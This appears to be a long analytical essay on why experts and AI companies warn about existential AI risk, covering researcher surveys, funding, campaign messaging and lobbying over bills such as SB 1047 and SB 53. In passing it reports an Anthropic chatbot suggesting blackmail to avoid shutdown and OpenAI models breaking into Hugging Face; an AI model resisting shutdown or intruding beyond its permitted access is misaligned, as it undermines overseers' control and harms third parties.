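After Coxon resigned, Hubinger said he personally put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts the risk at about 50%, without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects all three figures. In large surveys, the typical AI researcher gives about 5%, usually with no date.

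People who warn in public are evidently not typical of their field. One possible reason is that people who are already worried choose to work on safety. Once there, they may pick up assumptions from one another and come to depend on funders who share those assumptions. Campaigners may also lead with whatever message works best, even if something else worries them more.

### What AI researchers in general believe

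Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has run four surveys of people who publish at leading AI venues. The median respondent in both 2016 and 2022 gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", according to the project's *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022).

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. One version of its question about existential risk asked for the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave far higher figures. Of the respondents, 68% thought that good outcomes from AI that outperforms humans were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half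 of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

The fourth round took place in 2024. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, posted in 2026, sums up the answers in its full title as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Those answers were about two years old when Amodei published his essay, and they predated the models and the accident that he said changed his mind.

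A team at University College London (UCL) got a very different result when it asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted 3,718 answers by hand. About 3% named existential risk. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam answered, "Our survey suggests not". Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%).

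Both results can be right, because the two teams measured different things. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will end humanity, and is certain that AI-generated fake videos are already widespread in elections. Her estimate would match the median in the AI Impacts survey, and she would name misinformation as her greatest worry in the UCL survey. An open question about people's greatest worry shows what comes to mind first, but gives little information about how likely they think other risks are. For example, only 4.0% of the UCL respondents named privacy, but this doesn't mean that AI researchers are unconcerned about it.

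The UCL figure also depends on how the team sorted the answers. They counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately from existential risk (3.4%). Together the three could reach at most 8.4%, which would put them fourth, just behind misinformation. The combined figure may be lower because one answer could fall under several headings and some worries about control concern present systems. Karanam's observation that no single fear dominates the field is better supported.

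Wording also matters within a single survey. In 2023, respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but put the even chance that all occupations could be automated at 2116, 69 years later, though the two events sound almost the same. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. An earlier survey by another team used a question similar to the one from AI Impacts and got a median of 2% for an extremely bad outcome, so the 5% figure is rough.

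Researchers agree most widely when the wording is broad. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found that 68% of the machine-learning researchers surveyed wanted their field to give AI safety a higher priority, up from 47% in a similar 2016 survey. The questionnaire described safety as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, which are goals few engineers would object to.

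More recent surveys have asked different questions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study from late 2025, in which 272 experts gave estimates over several rounds. For 18 of 24 risks, they put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 above 10% if business continued as usual. But a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses, which is far short of extinction. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. People can hold that view without having a particular probability of extinction in mind.

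### Who answers, and who does not

Most researchers don't answer these surveys. AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people in 2023 and heard back from 15%. The UCL survey had a response rate of 4%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which Grace defends her method against a competitor's. If worried people are more likely to answer, both surveys will overstate how worried researchers are.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, considered how large this effect might be in a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. About 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% probability to extinction or a similarly bad outcome. If a share *p* of all researchers is worried, and worried researchers were three times as likely to answer as the rest, they would make up 3*p* / (3*p* + 1 − *p*) of the respondents. This equals 0.4 when *p* is about 0.18, so the true figure would be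 nearer 20% than 40%. Christiano called that a significant revision, though nearly one in five researchers would still give a probability of at least 10%.

The real bias is probably smaller. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. The best evidence comes from respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of machines smarter than humans. They are unlikely to have taken part out of fear, and AI Impacts found that their median was also 5%.

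But this defence also shows that the number can't owe much to careful thought, since people who could hardly remember thinking about the subject gave the same number as everybody else. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, made a similar complaint in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis, and he declined to take part because many of the questions were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective. For some, respondents had to assume that AI able to outperform humans at everything would eventually exist. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions never specified how extinction would happen.

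Grace accepts that the forecasts are rough but argues that they are still useful for rebutting the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. The surveys support the conclusion that some people in the field are worried, even if Christiano's pessimistic example is correct, but they don't justify treating 5% as a measurement of the danger.

### Worried people choose safety work

If fear leads people into safety research, safety researchers will be more worried than other AI researchers even before anyone has trained or paid them. Judging the whole field by their opinions would therefore exaggerate how worried it is.

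The audience at a public event on existential risk at Harvard University is an extreme example. The organisers asked them a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an average answer of 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers. The audience answered before the event began, so the speakers could not have caused the difference. Self-selection is the most likely reason, though the audience also answered a slightly different question, more than two years after the researchers, when AI had advanced a good deal.

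The same pattern appears across professions. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are "generally overstated", on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The safety researchers' average is based on only about ten people, most of them from a single Cambridge fellowship programme that also funded the survey.

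Selection also works in the other direction, because people who are excited about AI are more likely to make a career of building it, and those who become frightened may leave. When Coxon resigned, Anthropic's staff became slightly less worried on average, though nobody had changed their mind. A survey of the remaining staff would not include his view.

If a hundred safety researchers all say the risk is high, that is therefore weaker evidence than if a hundred randomly chosen researchers said so. But selection doesn't show that any of them is wrong. Some may have gone into safety work because they noticed a real problem early, and a sceptic still has to answer their arguments.

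### Training and shared assumptions

People who learn the same concepts tend to start from the same premises, so they may agree more than the evidence warrants. If this shapes views on AI risk, people who know the concepts of safety research would tend to be more worried than people who don't, even within the same profession.

To test this, Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, and about 10% replied. Their beliefs fell into two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that others overstated the risks. Other respondents saw AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself.

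Those who saw AI as a tool were also less familiar with the vocabulary of safety research. One term, *instrumental convergence*, describes the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Only 21% of respondents knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Another, *scalable oversight*, means ways of supervising systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among people who knew that term, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of those who didn't know it. Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

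The evidence for this is fairly weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so knowledge of the term accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. Worry could also come first, since people who are already worried have a reason to read about safety. People can also accept an idea without knowing its name. About half of the respondents (51%) thought that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts.

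Field's survey also included a small experiment that randomly assigned each participant one of four short readings: a passage on alignment by Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. Opinions barely changed, and the readings had no statistically significant effect. If unfamiliarity were the main obstacle, Russell's clear explanation might have changed opinions more, although a few minutes of reading teaches far less than training would.

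The safety researchers in the sample knew less than the others about practical machine learning, so a sceptic could equally argue that worry comes from not knowing how the systems work. Both arguments attribute the other side's opinion to a lack of knowledge.

In this survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. These people could sign a warning and also complain about alarmism without contradicting themselves.

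In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how shared assumptions spread in the field. They traced its founding ideas to the study of existential risk, long-termism and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. After examining web forums and careers advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions, they argued that community building and knowledge production reinforce each other. A newcomer may encounter the arguments, make friends and find a first job within the same community.

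Their account explains how a belief could persist in such a community whether or not it is true. But most academic fields also have their own forums, prizes and careers advice. How often people outside the community check its claims matters more, and Navaie (2026) has begun to measure this in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its central claim, although nine discussed their limitations. One person did all the coding and had no comparison group of ordinary AI papers, so the pilot can't show that alignment researchers check less than other AI researchers do. Navaie argues that they need to check more, because they are trying to show that something terrible will never happen.

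### Who counts as an expert on risk

In 1983 the American sociologist Thomas Gieryn introduced the term *boundary-work* for the way scientists draw a line between science and everything else to win authority, resources or independence. One of his examples was the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who competed with the Church and with engineers for public respect. Tyndall described science as practical and grounded in facts when he contrasted it with religion, and as a theoretical search for truth, worth pursuing for its own sake, when he contrasted it with engineering. Both descriptions were partly true, and he used whichever one excluded the rival in question.

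Researchers also disagree about which AI risks deserve attention. Those in AI ethics usually start from harm that has already happened and the people it happened to, so a forecast about superintelligence can look to them like speculation. Those in AI safety are more likely to reason about systems that don't exist yet, so a list of present harms can seem to them to miss the largest danger. The distraction hypothesis is the idea that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms, and it is partly a claim about which group should be heard first.

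Surveys become part of this contest because somebody has to decide whom to ask. AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published in six venues. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, objected in Scientific American that these did not include the two main conferences on AI and ethics, which she called the "top AI venues" for that subject. Respondents also make claims about who counts as a scientist. When Field asked participants what they found implausible in the readings, one rejected extrapolating from trends and wrote, "Anyone with a scientific brain knows that you simply cannot do that."

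The division also affects everyday research. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. Nearly everyone saw value in studying how AI affects people, but technical researchers valued such studies less than the others did and worked with other disciplines less often. Some technical researchers complained that their own field reduces harm to a single score. Most participants came from a conference meant to bring safety and ethics together, so the two groups are probably further apart than these results suggest.

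Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh followed their 2025 review of safety papers with a further study of the divide in 2026. As Bo and colleagues summarise it, researchers confront the other camp, ignore it, work alongside it in separate compartments, or try to build critical bridges to it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour the last approach. The other three can all keep a disagreement going without anyone having to test it.

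Listeners cannot tell who is right just by identifying boundary-work. Gieryn also wrote about the anatomists of Edinburgh, who kept phrenologists out of science. The anatomists were protecting their own authority, but they were also right to reject the phrenologists' claim that the shape of a skull reveals character.

### Money and careers

People paid to work on a danger have a reason to avoid concluding that it is small. If funding shapes warnings, we would expect researchers to study what donors care about and campaigners to avoid demands that would hurt their donors.

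Over the past decade, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars to persuade elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. The money created a supply of trained people who found work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Two of the most influential donors, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn, were also early investors in Anthropic.

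Political groups with money from Meta, OpenAI and allies of Trump accuse the movement of promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, denies that safety advocates raise the alarm to help AI companies, but he sees "a real risk" that many of them are too close to the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them. If he is right, the money makes warnings milder, though people usually suspect the opposite. It has not done so at the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded and which wants to prohibit the superintelligence that companies like Anthropic are working towards.

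AI Impacts has faced similar suspicions. Some of its money came from Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. Grace replies in the AI Impacts FAQ that funding for such surveys has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please any particular donor. She adds that much of the money goes to respondents, to reduce bias.

This is a good answer to the charge that she rigged the results, but a weaker one to the worry that donors choose whose questions get asked. An organisation that studies the long-term future asked for the probability of extinction, and a UCL centre for responsible innovation asked an open question about worries. Their headlines could differ as they did without anyone distorting an answer.

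There is little evidence that employers determine what researchers fear. Karanam found that about the same proportion of researchers named existential risk in universities as in industry. If company researchers were spreading fear to promote their products, they would probably mention extinction more often than university researchers, though they would have little reason to promote products in a confidential survey. Field's industry respondents were the most likely to call the risks overstated, but there were only about 18 of them, and the result could be explained just as well by people with that view choosing to work in industry as by salaries influencing their views.

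To separate the two explanations, someone would have to follow the same people as they changed jobs, which these surveys don't do. Individual careers offer evidence for both. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic in 2022 and later founded Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how AI might evade human control. He now has a professional interest in the danger, but he first gave up a job at a frontier company.

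### Choosing what to say

Campaigners who fear extinction don't always talk about it. In October 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 people in the United States, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. For each question, they saw four messages and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition.

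Messages about jobs came first. The three messages about children also did well and performed most consistently. Existential risk scored lowest overall. People aged 18 to 24 were slightly more receptive to it, but even they ranked it fourth out of six.

A test of this kind only ranks messages against one another, so one theme would have come last even if all 18 messages had moved people to act. The result is also more than a year old, and Coxon's posts have since found a huge audience, although that doesn't show their readers would sign a petition.

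Trippenbach and colleagues say their own worry about catastrophe motivated their research. They write of the safety community, "We were all moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger." Because they think most people avoid reminders of death and find an AI takeover too abstract, they advise campaigners to begin with everyday harms. For example, public anger over chatbots and teenage suicide might lead to compulsory testing, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, which governments could later use against larger dangers. They admit that the plan may fail, because politicians might stop at parental controls.

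A listener therefore cannot tell from a campaigner's message what the campaigner fears most. Nor can the listener assume that the campaigner has a greater, unstated fear, since someone who talks about jobs may be worried only about jobs.

Some campaigners now pay other people to deliver the message. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration got 1.6 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month. A separate eight-week fellowship in Berkeley required experienced creators to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society. The fellows didn't all have to talk about extinction, and one of them, Janet Oganah, mostly discusses AI and work.

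Hank Green, a popular science presenter, made an episode of his programme SciShow that ControlAI sponsored. He told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", but that he wants viewers to hear a variety of opinions. The episode may be accurate, but it isn't evidence that Green shares the sponsor's fear, and viewers who trust his judgment need to know who paid for it.

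### When persuasion becomes misleading

Everyone who speaks in public leaves things out, and choosing the true statement an audience cares about most is not deceptive in itself. Suppose a campaigner who fears human extinction tells a mother about chatbots that have harmed teenagers and asks her to support compulsory safety testing. The harm is real, the testing would address it, and the campaigner would want the testing for that reason alone. The mother gets what she was promised, even though the campaigner has another reason for wanting the testing.

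Suppose the campaigner then adds her name to a list and presents it to legislators as support for a superintelligence ban she never endorsed. The campaigner has told no lies about chatbots but has misled the legislators about her views, much as Tegmark did when he counted people without an opinion as opponents of a race.

A message can also leave people with a false belief about the facts. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an experiment in which an Anthropic chatbot suggested that it could resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. Few people watched it. Spartz then replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, based on a detail deep in Anthropic's research paper, and the video reached 10 million views. Someone who sees only the title, however, may well conclude that a chatbot has killed a person.

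The advice of Trippenbach and colleagues has a subtler version of this problem. They explain that people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of an example, so one widely reported suicide makes such deaths seem more frequent than they may be. They then recommend vivid stories of present harm "regardless of how common they may be". A campaigner who follows this advice knows in advance that some listeners will overestimate the danger. Campaigners could remove much of the objection by giving the known numbers along with the story, or by saying that nobody has good numbers, though the story might then get less attention.

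### Disagreement without hidden motives

Selection, training, money and tactics all explain a warning by something about the person who gives it. People may also disagree simply because they have different beliefs about how AI works and what it will do next.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, December 2025, revised September 2026) looked for the points at which opposing arguments diverge. It used several language models to analyse 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview programme popular with technologists. The models broke each guest's argument into premises and sorted these into facts about the present, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, value judgments and definitions. The study then compared optimistic with pessimistic arguments to find *root* disagreements, which don't depend on any other disagreement between the two speakers.

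Guests talk about some kinds of premise more than others, so a plain count of root disagreements would be misleading. Koçak and colleagues compared each kind's share of the root disagreements with its share of all premises. The results for existential risk are below, with definitions making up the remainder.

| Kind of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
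| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how likely an existential catastrophe is. LeCun thinks the chance is practically zero. He expects AI to improve gradually, with good systems available to counter bad ones. Yampolskiy has put the chance at 99%. He expects systems that modify themselves, and thinks people would get no second chance after a failure.

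The debate on jobs looked similar, with forecasts accounting for nearly half of the root disagreements. Values seemed to matter more in arguments about AI companions, where guests disagreed about what counts as a genuine relationship, but there were too few of these arguments to be sure.

If this is right, accusations of bad faith often miss the point, and evidence about how AI behaves could bring some people's views closer together, though perhaps not quickly. Koçak and colleagues cite an earlier project in which experts with opposing views on AI risk discussed them for months and hardly converged.

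The study is limited because podcast guests are not a representative sample of researchers and language models did most of the reading, although two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation. Speakers also leave many of their values unstated. The study used the models to infer these values, assuming that each speaker meant to be coherent, though not necessarily honest.

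Koçak and colleagues state that they make no claims about why speakers argue as they do, and that what people say in public may differ from their private reasoning. Their results therefore can't rule out the influence of motives, because a motive may affect what a speaker predicts. Owning shares in an AI company might lead a guest to sincerely find gradual progress more plausible, and this would appear in the models as a disagreement about the future.

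## What AI companies gain and lose by warning

AI companies have far more at stake than a podcast guest who owns some of their shares. In a late September 2026 report carried by ABC News, the Associated Press asked what Anthropic and OpenAI stood to gain by announcing that their own products were dangerous. The analysts, experts and former government evaluators who spoke to the agency pointed to the companies' upcoming stock listings and a chance to set the terms of their own safety rules. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. Liz Bourgeois of OpenAI said that safety "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves".

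People who say that warnings are good for business can mean that a warning advertises the product, helps bring about a convenient law, wins over employees and the public, or protects the company from lawsuits. Each of these effects depends on different people, so evidence that warnings attract investors doesn't show that they produce favourable laws.

### Danger as advertising

A warning works as advertising only if listeners conclude that anything able to kill everyone is very capable. Investors must then pay more for the company, or customers must buy more from it, and the extra money must exceed whatever the company loses by frightening people.

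Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, makes the best case that warnings about AI help sell it, in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. He does not accuse anybody of lying, and writes that the risks and the rewards of a trillion-dollar stock listing can both be real. He argues that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could cause extinction. As he puts it, "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails." He includes Coxon's posts in the sales pitch, "intentional or not".

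Those last words make his argument hard to refute, because they limit it to the effect of a warning, not the motive. The argument explains why executives warn only if they know that fear sells and warn for that reason, and we would then expect to see some signs that they do.

Serazio studied more than seventy commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. Companies pay to show AI organising a book club or writing a child's fan letter. If they thought the threat of extinction sold software, they would presumably use it in their advertisements.

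AI companies may save their warnings for investors. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* suggests that talk of immense and dangerous power implies that only a few companies can build AI safely, which helps with fundraising but is a "scary pitch to consumers". Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has argued that responsible developers should build the most powerful AI, with strong guardrails, before less careful competitors do. In February 2026, Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. We can't tell from the size of the investment whether investors were attracted by this argument or by the company's revenue.

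Another sign would be warnings that grow stronger when a company needs money. The journalist Garrison Lovely collected executives' statements in late 2024 for Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, and Altman's warnings became milder over time. In February 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In 2023, when OpenAI was much richer, he said he did not think we would all go extinct. An essay he published in September 2024 did not mention extinction. Amodei also turned to the benefits of AI as Anthropic grew, publishing a 14,000-word essay in October 2024 on how well things could go. Lovely concluded that if these companies had ever needed fear to attract investors and engineers, they no longer did.

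The warnings returned in September 2026, when both companies were preparing to sell shares. That timing fits the advertising explanation, but it also fits the simpler one that the companies were responding to a break-in in July, when OpenAI's models broke into another company. The incident advertised the models' skill at hacking, but a bank that read about it might reasonably hesitate to give such a model access to its accounts.

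### Capture, bootleggers and Baptists

The suspicion of regulatory capture comes from economics. In 1971 George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued that industries often seek regulation because a government can subsidise them, keep newcomers out of their market, hold back substitutes for their products or fix prices. He thought industries tend to win such favours because a few companies each have a lot to gain and can easily organise, whereas the cost is spread across millions of people who barely notice it. One of his tests used the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks competed with railways mainly over short distances, and the limits tended to be stricter in states where the average rail journey was short.

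Large AI companies could benefit from regulation that costs every company the same amount. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A compulsory testing programme that cost $10 million a quarter would use up about 0.06% of that, but all the revenue of a start-up that took in $10 million a quarter. Anthropic could sincerely object to the expense and still gain an advantage over smaller competitors.

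Bruce Yandle, a former economist at the Federal Trade Commission, described in 1983 how such rules gain respectable supporters. Baptists in the American South wanted laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold it illegally, wanted the same laws because legal shops would have to close for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a moral reason to vote for the law, and the bootleggers could share their profits with those politicians. The two groups didn't need to conspire or even speak to each other.

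A bootlegger's support for a law is not evidence about whether Sunday drinking does harm. A bootlegger can also be a devout Baptist. But the allies want different things once the law is in place, because the Baptists also want the police to raid the illegal stills. Telling them apart requires looking at the details of a rule, especially the parts that would restrict the people who profit from it.

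Karpf, the critic who granted that Amodei is sincere, looks at these details. He calls the plan in Amodei's essay "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic". He says the government would make every competitor adopt the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, and Anthropic could revise its proposals whenever they got in its way. He also notes that Amodei is not worried enough to delay selling shares. Karpf would rather see existing law enforced, and cites Lina Khan, a former head of the FTC, who thinks the commission could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

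Karpf's strongest objection is that the outside evaluators would lack government backing. Amodei offers bank supervisors as a precedent, but Karpf replies that they have power because the government put them there and can fine the bank. Without that backing, he expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed. He predicts that evaluators who sit beside Anthropic's engineers and earn a fifth as much will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic.

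This is a good reason to want evaluators with legal powers, but it is weaker evidence of motive. A company that believes testing prevents disasters will start testing, and then it will want its competitors to test too, partly because they could cause the disaster and partly because it does not want to be the only one paying for tests. Its proposals will look like an attempt to impose its own habits on its rivals. To distinguish sincere concern from a desire for competitive advantage, we need cases where a rule would impose a new burden on the company.

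Companies can also benefit from alleging regulatory capture. *Reverse regulatory capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes companies that do this to escape regulation. The tactic works better the more the public distrusts corporate power.

### What the companies did about actual bills

Legislators have given AI companies several chances to show which rules they want. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024 and, in 2025, added a voluntary code to help developers of general-purpose models comply. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and be able to shut those models down, and would have let the state sue over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed a milder bill, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's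 RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has similar rules.

| Company | EU AI Act | SB 1047 | SB 53 and RAISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed the code | Asked for changes, then cautiously favoured it | Endorsed SB 53; thought an early version of RAISE too broad but welcomed the final law |
| OpenAI | Lobbied to keep general-purpose models out of the strictest category, and later signed the code | Opposed it | Opposed SB 53, then asked California to strengthen it; welcomed RAISE after the signing |
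| Google | Lobbied to shift duties to the businesses that use its models, and later signed the code | Opposed it | Left most of the public argument to trade associations |
| Meta | Refused to sign the code | Opposed it | Called SB 53 a positive step after the signing, and funded a campaign group for lighter state rules |

OpenAI's early record has the widest gap between what the company said and what it did. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate to create an agency to license powerful models. The same month he told reporters that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, though he took this back within days. TIME then revealed that OpenAI had privately argued to European officials that GPT-3 was not by itself a high-risk system. In 2024 OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, arguing that the federal government should make such rules.

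A company that asks for regulation in general but resists each particular bill may want no binding rules, or only rules it has helped to write. Stigler described industries that wanted a law and got it, which doesn't quite fit either case. Critics who say "capture" when a company supports a bill and "greed" when it opposes one can explain either choice. The theory is useful only if someone says beforehand which rules the company should want.

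Anthropic helped to soften SB 1047 and then gave it lukewarm support. In July 2024 the company refused to support the bill unless legislators changed it, because it objected to the state stepping in before any harm had occurred. The legislators accepted several of its changes, and in August Amodei told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Lansing (2026) writes in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* that the company publicly opposed the bill and then endorsed the far weaker SB 53, a summary that omits this later support. Elon Musk backed SB 1047 more plainly than Anthropic did, although it would have covered xAI.

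SB 53 fits Karpf's prediction closely. In its endorsement, Anthropic said that it already published a policy and reports of the kind the bill required, that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar approaches, and that the law would now hold everyone to this standard. It argued that without a law, competition could tempt developers to cut back on safety as their models became more powerful. A sincere company would also give this reason. Anthropic also praised the bill for exempting start-ups and smaller companies. The exemption removes most of the advantage in my example of the $10 million start-up, because the start-up would pay nothing.

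The companies also did not design the law alone. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* traces its main provisions to a group of AI experts whom Newsom had convened. But Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that legislators weakened the bill under pressure from the technology industry and gave up provisions on safety and liability.

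OpenAI changed its position after its models broke into Hugging Face, an incident that no California rule had required it to disclose. In August 2026 it asked the state to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The extension would impose a new duty on OpenAI as well as its competitors. But the company defined the incidents to be covered narrowly, as conduct that could bypass another party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. This definition fits the Hugging Face break-in but excludes many other possible accidents.

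Frontier AI companies disagreed over a proposal for strict rules in Massachusetts, which suggests that they do not share an interest in such rules. The proposal would have outside organisations assess a model's dangers every 120 days by their own standards and publish the results, though the state could not stop a company's work. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Split as Massachusetts Pushes Nation’s Toughest AI Safety Rules* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were divided over it, and The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that Google sided with OpenAI.

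They have also funded opposing political campaigns. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a group that supports congressional candidates who favour AI safety rules. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) compares this with the $125 million that Leading the Future planned to spend on candidates who favour lighter regulation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is a donor to Leading the Future. Anthropic may expect to profit from safety rules, but if so, some very rich people in the same industry have concluded that those rules would hurt their own interests.

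### The bill that leaked

Anthropic's own proposals for the United States offer a more direct test. In June 2026 it published a framework that would require frontier developers to test their models, publish summaries, hire at least one independent evaluator and protect their models from theft. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations, according to Quartz (2026). Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reported that Anthropic also asked Congress not to override state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks.

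On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Companies could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The bill would also override some state laws.

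Anthropic's draft AI bill infuriated campaigners who had treated the company as an ally. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in Congress. He argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than under existing law, and that it appeared to put business interests ahead of safety. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described a company on the defensive after years as the industry's champion of safety.

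Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said congressional offices had wanted to see what the June framework might look like as a bill. He said the draft did not include everything Anthropic would like, in part because the ideas in Amodei's essay on pacing were too new. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepted that nobody opens negotiations with a perfect bill, but objected that a company that circulates a weak text makes it the starting point for everyone else. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic had promised to revise part of the draft.

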